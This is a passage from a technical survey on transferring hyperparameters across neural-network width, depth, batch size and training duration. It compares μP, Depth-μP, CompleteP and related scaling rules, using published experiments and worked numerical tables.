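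The second problem can matter on images. Haas and colleagues combined SP's initialization with μP's learning rates and trained perceptrons on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The highest stable learning rate was the same at every width, but the best rate fell as the networks widened. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the learning rate transferred as well as under μP in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 once SP's input layer had a constant learning rate. So correcting the input layer is enough in some image networks but not in others.

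### Transfer without identical features

The same learning rate can suit every width even when networks of different widths don't learn the same features. Haas and colleagues trained SP networks with the learning rate scaled by 1/√n, and the best base rate was roughly constant across widths. Yet in theory the input layer of these networks learns less and less as they widen, and their measurements confirmed this.

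The quantities that do match across widths are also weak evidence of which features a network learns. Kosson and colleagues compared the size of the changes in a layer's output. Two networks can both change their activations by 1% per step while moving them in unrelated directions. Ghosh and colleagues compared how much the dominant directions lower the loss, but different directions could lower it by the same amount.

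Their explanation requires wide and narrow networks to differ. The remainder improves with width and leaves the best learning rate almost unchanged. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* proves that something similar can happen in its linear model, where some random differences between narrow and infinitely wide networks change the loss but, to leading order, do not shift the best learning rate.

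Learning rate transfer is still some evidence that training proceeds similarly at different widths, at least in the part that dominates the average loss. It is much weaker evidence about rare or difficult inputs, where the CIFAR-10 networks differed most. A learned goal may be visible only on such inputs.

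## How must the rules change when depth grows?

The width rules don't cover added depth, which gives a network more matrices rather than larger ones. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, trained image networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Under μP, the best learning rate stayed the same as the networks widened but shifted as they deepened.

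### How the contributions of many blocks add up

In a residual network, block l reads the residual stream hₗ and adds something to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + m Fₗ(hₗ)

Here Fₗ is the block's computation and m is a fixed number called the block multiplier. Ordinary transformers have m = 1. Each transformer block adds to the stream twice, once after attention and once after its small perceptron, but this changes only the constants.

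With LayerNorm at the entrance to each block, the width rules keep the size of Fₗ(hₗ) near 1, but they don't control the sum over L blocks. As with the sums over units in a layer, the random contributions of untrained blocks add up to about √L. The changes from a training step add up to about L, because the step adjusts every block to lower the same loss. With m = 1, going from 4 blocks to 64 raises the random sum from 2 to 8 and the sum of the training changes from 4 to 64.

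Without LayerNorm, the stream's variance grows far faster because each block's output is proportional to the stream it receives. Each block roughly doubles the variance, so 64 blocks multiply it by about 2⁶⁴. If each block's output is scaled by m = 1/√L, each block multiplies the variance by only 1 + 1/L, and the total growth stays below a factor of 2.72 at any depth.

### Two choices for the block multiplier

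Suppose the multiplier is m = L^−α. Before training, the blocks together contribute about m√L, which stays bounded only if α is at least 1/2. During training, the aligned changes must add up to about 1, so each block may change the stream by 1/L. If a weight update changes the block's own output by ΔF, then

m ΔF = 1/L,  so  ΔF = L^(α−1)

Under Adam, the learning rate for the blocks must scale in the same way, in addition to its width factor. If α were above 1, ΔF would have to grow with depth. That leaves α from 1/2 to 1, and most research concerns those two endpoints.

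| Quantity | 1/√L rule, 4 blocks | 1/√L rule, 64 blocks | 1/L rule, 4 blocks | 1/L rule, 64 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block multiplier | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Adam learning rate factor | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Total random contribution before training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total aligned change per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from 4 to 64 blocks means dividing both the multiplier and the learning rate by 4 under the 1/√L rule. Under the 1/L rule, the multiplier is divided by 16 and the learning rate stays the same. The learning rate scales differently in plain gradient descent because the gradient of a block's weights already contains the multiplier. It stays constant under the 1/√L rule and has to grow in proportion to L under the 1/L rule.

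Both rules let training move the stream by the same amount at any depth. They differ in how much the random starting weights contribute. Bordelon and colleagues derived the limit of the 1/√L rule as width and depth both go to infinity. In that limit, a unit's activation follows a random walk through the network from the starting weights, plus a smooth drift from training. Under the 1/L rule, the random walk fades as the network deepens.

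### The case for 1/√L

When Bordelon and colleagues added the 1/√L multiplier to μP, the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 transferred across both width and depth. Normalization layers without the multiplier had restored transfer only partly. In vision transformers they trained with Adam on Tiny ImageNet, the learning rate transferred with or without the multiplier, but models without it stopped benefiting from extra depth sooner.

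They also measured how quickly real networks approach the limit, which they approximated with the average output of many networks of width 512 and depth 128. After 250 training steps, narrow networks were still some distance from this average no matter how many blocks they had. In wide networks, the distance shrank roughly as 1/L. A small model therefore has to be wide enough and deep enough to approximate a large one.

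In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) classified every combination of block multiplier L^−α and weight update L^−γ, taking width to infinity first and then depth. Training deep networks is unstable if α + γ is below 1, and they don't learn if it is above 1. Both rules in the table satisfy α + γ = 1, so we can't choose between them on stability alone.

The paper's criterion for choosing a rule is feature diversity, which is how much the stream differs between nearby blocks. When α is above 1/2, nearby blocks of a very deep network have almost the same output, so many of them are redundant. Only α = γ = 1/2 avoids this. This rule is called Depth-μP, and by this standard it is the single best choice for networks with one layer per block. The team used it to train networks with thousands of blocks and found that hyperparameters transferred across depth.

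One objection to Depth-μP is that training might make the blocks alike, so that their contributions add up to more than √L. In the extreme case, every block would multiply the stream by the same factor of 1 + 1/√L. With 64 blocks, the stream would grow by a factor of (1 + 1/8)⁶⁴, or about 1,900, compared with about 2.7 under the 1/L rule. *Tensor Programs VI* argues that, in practice, random starting weights and the reduced learning rate keep the blocks from becoming this similar.

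The result is much less favorable for blocks with two or more layers, which include those of every standard transformer. For these blocks, the paper found fundamental limitations in every infinite-depth limit it considered. If a very deep network is to keep its feature diversity, the layers within a block can only add their changes together, when they should multiply them. Networks with multi-layer blocks did worse than networks with one-layer blocks, and their best hyperparameters shifted as depth grew. The problem appeared both in simple residual networks and in a transformer trained on web text.

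### Why CompleteP uses 1/L

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argued for the other end of the range. They explain the difference with a block that has two weights, a and b, and a stream that is a single number:

h → h + m a b h

If a training step changes the weights by Δa and Δb, the block's contribution changes by

m (a Δb + b Δa) h + m Δa Δb h

The first term is what a linear approximation of the block would give. The second exists only because the two weights multiply each other.

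Under the 1/√L rule, m, Δa and Δb all have size 1/√L. The first term is then about 1/L, as it should be, but the second is about 1/L^1.5. The second term is 1/2 the size of the first at 4 blocks, 1/8 at 64 and 1/32 at 1,024, so a block in a very deep network behaves almost linearly in its own weights. Dey and colleagues call this block lazy, by analogy with the kernel regime. The network as a whole still learns features, because its many blocks together change the residual stream by an amount that does not depend on depth.

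Under the 1/L rule, Δa and Δb don't shrink with depth, so both terms are about 1/L and their ratio stays the same. Dey and colleagues named this parameterization CompleteP because no layer becomes lazy with respect to its own weights or those of earlier layers. They suggest that this also explains why the best learning rate transfers across depth. The best learning rate for a shallow model depends on both terms, so it is unlikely to suit a deep model in which one of them has almost vanished. A block with a single layer has no second term, which is why Depth-μP can work well there.

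CompleteP is also simple to implement. With AdamW, the only changes from μP are the 1/L multiplier and a smaller ε within the blocks, where the multiplier shrinks the gradients. The 1/√L rule also requires new learning rates for LayerNorm and bias parameters, and training was unstable without them.

Dey and colleagues tested the rules on language models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and initial weight scale drifted with depth under μP and the 1/√L rule but stayed stable under CompleteP. With settings tuned at 2 layers, deeper models consistently did better than shallower ones only under CompleteP. With a training set sized in proportion to the model, the learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss.

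They then compared models of different shapes with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The last column shows how much less compute CompleteP needed than μP to reach the same loss.

| Shape | Loss, μP | Loss, 1/√L rule | Loss, CompleteP | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| Width 832, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

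The 1/√L rule did worse than no correction for depth. For the 179-layer model, CompleteP also raised average accuracy on standard language tests from 52.0% under μP to 54.3%.

These savings apply to a developer who tunes a shallow model and copies the settings to a deeper one. Dey and colleagues say the gap is larger at 179 layers because μP's learning rate is further from its best value there. A team that retuned μP at full depth would probably gain less from switching. The savings estimate also depends on a curve fitted to only three model sizes, although these covered a 256-fold range of compute.

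CompleteP also makes deeper, narrower models more competitive. Developers often make a language model's width about 100 times its depth, a ratio that goes back to experiments under SP, where deep models were at a disadvantage. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with CompleteP stayed within 1% of the best loss at width-to-depth ratios as low as about 12, compared with 39 for μP. Deep, narrow models can suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time.

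### The disagreement in 2026

Two papers from 2026 derive CompleteP's multiplier by extending the spectral condition, which sets the allowed norms of weight matrices and their updates. Zheng and colleagues consider a block with two matrices, W₁ and W₂. Expanding one training step gives three kinds of change, and they require each to be as large as stability allows:

m‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L),  m‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L),  m‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

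Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the third gives m‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L). The width rules already set both starting norms to about 1, so m must be 1/L. Adding more layers to the block doesn't change this. If the block has only one layer, the third condition disappears and both 1/√L and 1/L are allowed, which explains why the earlier papers disagreed. The derivation isn't an independent argument for CompleteP, because the third condition, that the product of the two updates must not fade with depth, is essentially Dey and colleagues' requirement.

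Chickering and colleagues drop that requirement and estimate the norm of the whole stack of blocks. Each block can increase the norm by a factor of 1 + m, so L blocks can increase it by a factor of about 1 + mL, which stays bounded only if m is at most about 1/L. This assumes that the blocks' contributions don't cancel. In an untrained network they partly cancel, which is why their sum grows as √L, so the argument is less convincing there than for aligned updates.

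Zheng and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 256 layers, using Sophia and hybrids of AdamW with Muon, Muon-Kimi and Shampoo. The best learning rate generally shifted with depth under the 1/√L rule but shifted only slightly under the 1/L rule. The same happened when they added an extra layer to every attention and perceptron module. However, SP reached a lower loss with Sophia when they tuned it separately. With Muon-Kimi, the learning rate seemed to transfer across moderate depths even under SP, but not after they removed LayerNorm.

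*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) supports Depth-μP. It studies MuonH, a version of Muon that keeps each hidden matrix on a sphere by rescaling it to its starting Frobenius norm after every step. The developers of MuonH had claimed that its learning rate transfers across depth without any special rule. The new paper, which proposes a set of scaling rules called HyperP, shows that fixing the size of each matrix doesn't control the sum over blocks. MuonH also fixes the size of each update, so L aligned updates at learning rate η change the output by about Lmη. To keep this change constant, η must scale as 1/(mL). The paper scales m as 1/√L, so η must also scale as 1/√L, as in Depth-μP with Adam.

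The paper tests this on models with 8 to 24 blocks, increasing width in proportion to depth. With Depth-μP, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Without it, the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as the models grew, and raising the rate from its best value to 0.020 added 0.023 to the loss at 8 blocks but 0.098 at 20. When tuned separately at each depth, models with and without Depth-μP reached similar losses, so in this experiment Depth-μP reduced the tuning needed but did not produce a better model.

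HyperP's result is compatible with the case for CompleteP, because it shows that MuonH needs some depth rule but not that 1/√L is better than 1/L. The formula η = 1/(mL) also allows m = 1/L with a constant learning rate, which is CompleteP's choice. The depth experiment compared Depth-μP only with no depth rule, not with the 1/L rule. HyperP's proof keeps only the first-order effect of each update, so it omits the second-order term that the case for CompleteP depends on. The depth range was also narrow. The ratio between the two multipliers changes by a factor of only 1.7 between 8 and 24 blocks, compared with a factor of 8 over Dey and colleagues' range of 2 to 128 layers.

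For transformers, the evidence currently favors 1/L. *Tensor Programs VI* objects that 1/L makes neighboring blocks redundant. That objection still holds in theory, but Dey and colleagues' models improved with more layers anyway.

Depth is still the dimension to change most cautiously. In u-μP, which uses the Depth-μP rules, Blake and colleagues found that the best learning rate was constant across width, drifted slightly with training time and batch size, and drifted most with depth. They hadn't expected strong transfer across depth, given the limits reported in *Tensor Programs VI*. They advise using a proxy that differs from the target mainly in width and as little as possible in depth. This advice predates CompleteP, so it may now be too cautious for choosing a learning rate.

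The 1/√L and 1/L scaling rules, where L is the number of layers, lead to different limits as depth grows. The same shallow model can therefore roughly approximate two different deep models, which matters to anyone using it to predict what a large model will learn. When the training data fits more than one rule, depth may also affect which one the model learns, but learning rate transfer can't show whether it does.

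### Networks without residual connections

In a plain perceptron, each layer replaces the activations instead of adding to them, so there is no block multiplier to adjust. *Tensor Programs VI* credits Jelassi and colleagues with a rule for this case that scales the learning rate as L^−3/2, so going from 4 to 64 layers divides the learning rate by 64. The rule guarantees stability only for the first training step, and *Tensor Programs VI* describes it as unsuitable for residual networks.

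Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*. They choose the learning rate so that the squared change in activations after the first step, averaged over all layers or blocks, equals 1. This gives a single rule for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, in which the learning rate scales as L^−3/2. To test it, they searched for the best learning rate after one epoch on three image datasets, using plain gradient descent. The fitted exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57 and averaged −1.38. With Adam, the best learning rate fell more slowly with depth, with exponents of −1.21 for a convolutional network and −1.27 for a residual one. When they copied a learning rate between vision transformers of different depths, it typically missed the best value by a factor of 2. Rescaling it by the rule reduced the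 error to a factor of 1.14.

Part of the conflict with Depth-μP comes from where each rule puts the factor of 1/√L. Wu and colleagues put it in the starting weights of the residual blocks, while Depth-μP uses a fixed multiplier. Under plain gradient descent, moving the factor into the starting weights turns Depth-μP's constant learning rate into one that falls as 1/L. The two rules still differ by a factor of √L, and the exponents measured for residual networks, from −1.36 to −1.57, are closer to Wu and colleagues' −3/2 than to Depth-μP's −1. However, most of these measurements come from training for a single epoch, when the first few steps matter most, whereas Bordelon and colleagues trained for 20 epochs.

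The L^−3/2 rule also can't be combined with Depth-μP or CompleteP. It adjusts the learning rate of a network that has no depth-dependent multiplier, whereas those two methods change the network so that the tuned base rate can stay the same. Applying the rule to a CompleteP model would correct for depth twice. Going from 4 to 64 blocks would then make the learning rate 64 times too low.

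## Do hyperparameters carry over to longer training, larger batches and more data?

Developers usually train larger language models on more data. A common choice is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the tokens. μP's theory assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't cover this change.

In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) used more than 250 training runs to measure how training length affects the best learning rate. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best rate fell from 0.0015 at 25 billion tokens to 0.0006 at 100 billion and 0.0002 at 400 billion. It also fell with longer training when they used μP for the same model. A developer who reused the best rate for 100 billion tokens in a run of 800 billion would set it more than 3.5 times too high.

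Training duration seems to affect the best learning rate separately from width. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes two models trained under μP on up to 100 billion tokens, one twice as wide as the other. The best learning rate fell slightly as training got longer, but at each token budget it was nearly the same for both models. Developers can therefore keep using μP to transfer the learning rate across widths and add a rule to adjust it for duration.

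Below, D is the total number of training tokens and B is the number in each batch, so the number of steps is T = D/B.

### Changing the batch size

Hardware often determines the batch size. Small batches suit a search with many parallel runs, while the final run needs large ones to keep all the chips busy.

The gradient from one batch is the true gradient g plus random noise of size σ, which shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size. If each step is small, many steps add up to a steady drift along g plus a random walk. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes this motion. Two runs with different batch sizes follow roughly the same path if their drift and random walk match after the same amount of data.

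Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent on random batches. After k steps at learning rate η, it gives

drift: kηg,  variance of the random walk: kη²σ²

For a fixed amount of training data, making the batch four times as large cuts both the number of steps and the gradient noise variance σ² to a quarter. Multiplying the learning rate η by 4 restores the product of η and the number of steps, as well as the product ησ². This is the linear scaling rule, which practitioners found by experiment before theorists explained it.

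Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the rule for Adam. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which is about σ when noise dominates:

drift: kηg/σ,  variance of the random walk: kη²

Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so kη² is 0.1. With a batch four times as large, the run takes 25,000 steps and the noise σ halves. Doubling the learning rate to 0.002 keeps kη² at 0.1 and the drift at 100g/σ, where σ is the original noise. So for Adam, the learning rate grows as √B.

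Adam's averaging constants, β₁ and β₂, must also change with batch size, because they determine how many recent gradients Adam averages. For the average to cover the same amount of data, 1 − β has to grow in proportion to the batch size. A β₁ of 0.9 becomes 0.6 when the batch size quadruples. At ten times the original batch size it reaches 0, and beyond that the rule gives a meaningless negative value.

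The derivation also requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient, but large batches average the noise away. In tests by Malladi and colleagues, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 images changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 3 percentage points. According to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), matching the SDE alone can lead to wrong rules. Its method instead sets hyperparameters to preserve a bound on the expected loss.

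No scaling rule makes very large batches efficient. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fit the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss with

D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

where D_min is the fewest tokens that could reach that loss and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B_crit, training needs twice the minimum data, and at three times B_crit it needs four times the minimum. The critical batch size grew with the amount of training data but didn't depend on the size of the model.

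### The averaging time of AdamW

If u is the gradient after Adam's rescaling and λ is the weight decay setting, an AdamW step changes the weights w as follows:

w → (1 − ηλ)w − ηu = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−u/λ)

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that AdamW's weights are an exponential moving average of past updates. Each update's share shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this averaging time is 10,000 steps.

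An averaging time of 10,000 steps can be too long or too short, depending on the length of the run. If the run lasts 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the random starting weights remain in the final model at about 37% of their original size. If the run lasts a million steps, the final weights mostly reflect the last 1% of the data and contain more noise from individual batches. Keeping the averaging time at a fixed fraction of the run avoids both problems.

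Wang and Aitchison tested this on image networks, using subsets of ImageNet with 80 to about 1,280 images per class. As the dataset grew, the best weight decay fell sharply, while the best averaging time, measured in passes through the data, stayed fairly stable. They found the same pattern in a GPT model with 124 million parameters. They also proved a result for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are rescaled. Two training runs of such a network with different η and λ compute the same function throughout if they share the averaging time at every step and the size of the first update relative to the starting weights.

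Language models usually see each token only once, so Bergsma and colleagues measured the averaging time as a fraction of the run, B/(ηλD). For a model with 610 million parameters, the best fraction was the same for batches from 63 to 2,016 sequences, but it fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The best fraction therefore stays about the same when model and data grow in proportion, and roughly halves when the same model is trained on four times the data. This law was fitted to small runs and made good predictions for runs with about 1,000 times the compute.

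A larger batch means fewer steps, so ηλ has to increase to keep the fraction fixed. Bergsma and colleagues recommend changing only λ, because training became unstable above a certain learning rate. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes. The differences were small (0.005 or less) except at the three largest batch sizes.

### Rules for width, depth, batch and duration together

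Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, instead split the change equally between η and λ. They use a corrected version of CompleteP for width and depth, and they derive the rule for training duration from the rule for batch size.

Their argument begins with a run that uses four times the data by making each batch four times as large, with the same number of steps and the same hyperparameters. This only reduces the noise in the SDE, and in their test the best learning rate carried over almost perfectly. Adam's batch rule then converts this run to one with the original batch size and four times as many steps, which halves the learning rate. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate should therefore fall as 1/√D, where D is the amount of data, and their measurements closely matched this.

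The table applies their rules to an example run.

| Setting | Original run | Batch × 4, same data | Data × 4, same batch | Both × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 | 25,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| β₂ | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9875 | 0.95 |
| Averaging time in steps | 10,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

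The averaging time is a tenth of the run in every column, which agrees with Wang and Aitchison. For a model of fixed size, though, Bergsma and colleagues would reduce that fraction to a twentieth when the data quadruples.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that the learning rate transferred across depth with both the 1/√L and the 1/L block multipliers, and their largest model did slightly better with 1/√L. This contradicts the experiments behind CompleteP. They note that CompleteP's public code gives every weight the same Adam ε, contrary to the method's recommendation, but they don't show that this caused the difference. The case for 1/L in transformers is therefore weaker than those experiments suggested.

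They then tuned each kind of module separately. With 13 module types and additional adjustments by depth, there were 79 hyperparameters. Random search worked badly because the learning rate at which training abruptly diverges differs between modules by orders of magnitude. They instead searched near the best settings found so far, with a budget of 5,000 runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens. A model with the best shared hyperparameters had to train 2.3 times as long to match the result. After transfer to 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens, this factor shrank to 1.32. Either the transfer was imperfect or very large models benefit less from separate tuning, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

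All these runs lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, and the duration rule may not hold for other schedules. In a separate experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules for a model with 121 million parameters. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one, because a high learning rate makes faster progress early on but a low one gives a better final result. This matters to anyone using a well-tuned short run to predict a well-tuned long one.

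### How fast the learning rate should fall

Other measurements give a slower decline than 1/√D. Bjorck and colleagues found that the best rate fell as D^−0.32 in models with at least 760 million parameters, and faster in smaller ones. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the paper that proposed HyperP, reports the same exponent for MuonH:

η = 24.27 × D^−0.32

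The fit comes from a model with 208 million parameters. The formula lowers the learning rate from about 0.015 at 10.4 billion tokens to about 0.006 at 166.4 billion. When the researchers left out each token budget in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 1.5%. They then used one base learning rate for all their larger models. At the largest compute budget, HyperP was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline, though this figure reflects the whole method, not just the data rule.

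*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* also reports that an exponent of 1/2 is too large and uses 1/3. When the data grows 16-fold, an exponent of 1/2 divides the learning rate by 4, while an exponent of 0.32 divides it by about 2.4.

Part of the disagreement may come from weight decay. Bjorck and colleagues kept it at 0.1, so lowering the learning rate also lengthened the averaging time. Wang and Aitchison suspect that this makes the best rate fall more slowly, because a lower rate also weakens the early updates, which don't need to change. But MuonH, which cancels weight decay almost entirely by keeping each matrix at a fixed size, gives the same exponent of 0.32, which no accepted theory explains.

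### Fitting a law to the best learning rate

A developer can also skip parameterization theory, measure the best learning rate at several model sizes and token budgets, and extrapolate. Bjorck and colleagues did this under SP and obtained

η = 0.00155 × N^−0.23 × D^−0.32

where N is the number of parameters and both N and D are in billions. The formula also gave good predictions for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had left out of the fit. A separate fit to that architecture, using runs of up to 100 billion tokens, put the best rate for a trillion tokens at 0.000115. Meta had trained its Llama-1 model at 0.0003, more than 2.5 times as high.

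In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing a learning rate, fitting a scaling law and transferring the rate from a smaller model. For the fit, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell as N^−0.22 with parameter count N and as D^−0.35 with token count D. For transfer, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy under μP, with CompleteP's rule for depth and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule for training duration. They then used each method to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

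The fitted learning rate, shared by all layers under standard parameterization (SP), gave better results than μP at both model sizes. After a final training phase on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μP.

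This challenges μP, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason. The fit used four model sizes, while the transfer used one. The runs also held the learning rate constant until the final phase, whereas the duration rule comes from experiments with a cosine schedule. The rule's exponent is unlikely to be the main problem. When training grows from the proxy's 200 billion tokens to 500 billion, the rule divides the learning rate by 1.58 and the fitted exponent divides it by 1.38, a difference of only 15%.

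Zhou and colleagues also found that tuning separate learning rates for four groups of weights brought almost no improvement. They attribute this to QK-norm, a now common component that normalizes the queries and keys before attention compares them. With it, attention scores no longer grew with width under SP. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used QK-norm and still benefited from separate tuning, possibly because they searched far more settings at once.

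### Theory for training that lengthens with width

Kalra and Barkeshli point out that stable activations and updates don't guarantee a constant best learning rate when the steps far outnumber the units in a layer, because effects that shrink with width can accumulate over a long run. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi calculate how much these effects can accumulate before transfer fails, using a linear network with only one trainable matrix.

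In this network, each gradient step multiplies the error in every direction of the data by a constant factor. Let s_max and s_min be the strengths of the data's strongest and weakest directions. At the best learning rate for a long run, the error in both shrinks at each step by the factor

q = (s_max − s_min)/(s_max + s_min)

With strengths from 1 to 7, q is 3/4. A finite width n changes the strengths by about 1/√n, and over T steps this changes the remaining loss by a fraction of about T/√n. The best learning rate shifts by only about 1/√n, however long the run. But the loss becomes more sensitive to the learning rate as T grows, so the fractional cost of that shift is about T²/n. The ratio that decides whether transfer is fast is therefore

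(transfer cost)/(loss gap) ≈ T/(q√n)

Transfer is fast if this ratio goes to zero, which happens when T grows more slowly than √n. The proof assumes that the strongest and weakest directions are distinct and that both matter for the target.

Data that vary equally in every direction are again the exception. The best learning rate still approaches its limit as 1/√n, but the loss gap and the extra loss from transfer both shrink as n^−T, so their ratio doesn't go to zero even when T is fixed.

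Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues obtain a similar result for another linear model in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression*. Transfer is fast for any fixed number of steps T, but when T grows with n, their proof requires T and n to stay sufficiently far apart. The rates again depend on how strength is distributed across the data's directions.

Practical training runs for far more steps than the √n theorem covers. Wang and Aitchison trained small GPT models with widths from 256 to 1,024 for 250,000 steps, while √n at those widths is only 16 to 32. For √n to equal 250,000, the width would have to be 62.5 billion. Transfer may still work in such models, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Each step also reduces the loss much more in the linear network. With q = 3/4, 16 steps cut the loss to about a ten-thousandth of its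 starting value, whereas a language model improves slowly over its whole run.

The theorem also compares narrow and wide networks trained for the same number of steps. If a developer tunes a narrow model on a short run and then trains a wide one for much longer, neither linear model covers the change in duration. To account for that change, developers rely on the SDE argument and on fitted exponents, which still conflict.

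## What are the right limits for attention heads and mixture-of-experts layers?

A developer can widen a multilayer perceptron only by adding units to its layers, but can widen a transformer in several ways. Attention layers consist of separate heads, and a developer can add heads or enlarge each one. Many recent models also replace the small perceptron in each block with a set of perceptrons, called experts, and a developer can add experts or enlarge them. Each choice leads to a different limit, and in some limits parts of the network become copies of one another.

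### Enlarging each attention head

Each head scores pairs of tokens with its own queries and keys. It also computes a third list of numbers, the value, for every token. The head turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. The layer then combines the results of all its heads and adds them to the stream. With H heads whose queries and keys have d entries each, the width is n = Hd. A model of width 1,024 can have 16 heads with d = 64 or 64 heads with d = 16.

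Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, used dynamical mean-field theory to derive the limits for large d and for large H. They write the score as

score = (query · key)/d^α

where α is 1/2 in the original transformer and 1 in μP. μP's choice allows for the correlation between queries and keys that develops during training, but Bordelon and colleagues point out that smaller updates would also keep the scores from growing with d. Suppose α is 1/2 and a training step changes each entry of a key by only 1/√d. The score then changes by a sum of d aligned terms of size 1/√d, divided by √d, which is about 1 for heads of any size. However, they show that after two or more steps of plain gradient descent, the gradients grow without limit as d increases unless α is 1. Infinitely large heads therefore do need μP's 1/d, though for a different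 reason.

A serious drawback of this limit is that all heads in a layer have identical scores throughout training, so 16 heads compute nothing that a single head couldn't. With α = 1, an untrained head's scores have size 1/√d, so a very large head starts by giving every token the same weight. Training then changes the scores by averages over the d entries. In the limit, these averages are the same in every head because all heads draw their starting weights from the same distribution.

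Bordelon and colleagues tested this on vision transformers with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. With the 1/d scale, the variance of the scores across heads fell as 1/d², so doubling d cut it to a quarter. With the 1/√d scale and smaller updates, it didn't fall. The learning rate transferred about equally well under both rules, so a developer who checked only the learning rate wouldn't have noticed that the heads were becoming copies of one another with the 1/d scale.

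### Adding heads of a fixed size

The alternative is to keep d fixed and let H go to infinity. Each head's queries, keys, values and scores then follow a random path through training, drawn independently from the same distribution, because a head depends on the rest of the network only through averages. Averages over all heads become deterministic, and so do the network's outputs. Hron and colleagues showed this for untrained networks, and Bordelon and colleagues extended it to all of training. The result holds for either scaling of the scores.

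To measure how quickly real networks approach this limit, they trained two-layer vision transformers with heads of dimension 4 on CIFAR-5M, using ten random initializations for each number of heads, H. They approximated the limit with the average output of the largest models. As H grew, the test loss and its variation between initializations tended to fall. Early in training, the squared difference between a model's logits and the approximate limit shrank as 1/H, as the theory predicts for an average over H independent heads. Later in training, it shrank more slowly as H grew, so a model with a given number of heads approximates the limit less well late in a run than at the start.

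They also trained small language models with Adam for 10,000 steps, starting from 8 heads of dimension 8. Adding heads lowered the loss by similar amounts under both scalings. Enlarging the heads helped considerably more under 1/√d than under 1/d, which suggests that losing diversity hurts performance. If d stays fixed, the two scalings differ only by a constant factor.

The same theory further supports the 1/L block multiplier over 1/√L, because attention keeps learning under the 1/L rule. Under the 1/√L rule, the weights inside each block stop changing in the infinite-depth limit. If the heads are also infinitely large, their scores start at zero and stay there, so attention can only take a plain average over all tokens.

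Rigorous proofs so far cover simpler cases. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) treats one untrained layer without assuming infinitely many heads. Its predictions closely matched simulations at width 256 with either 1 or 256 heads. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) covers training, but only for a single layer. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) covers deep networks with infinitely many heads of fixed size. In real transformers, the residual stream gets wider as the number of heads grows, and the paper lists extending its method to this case as an open problem.

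### Grouped-query attention

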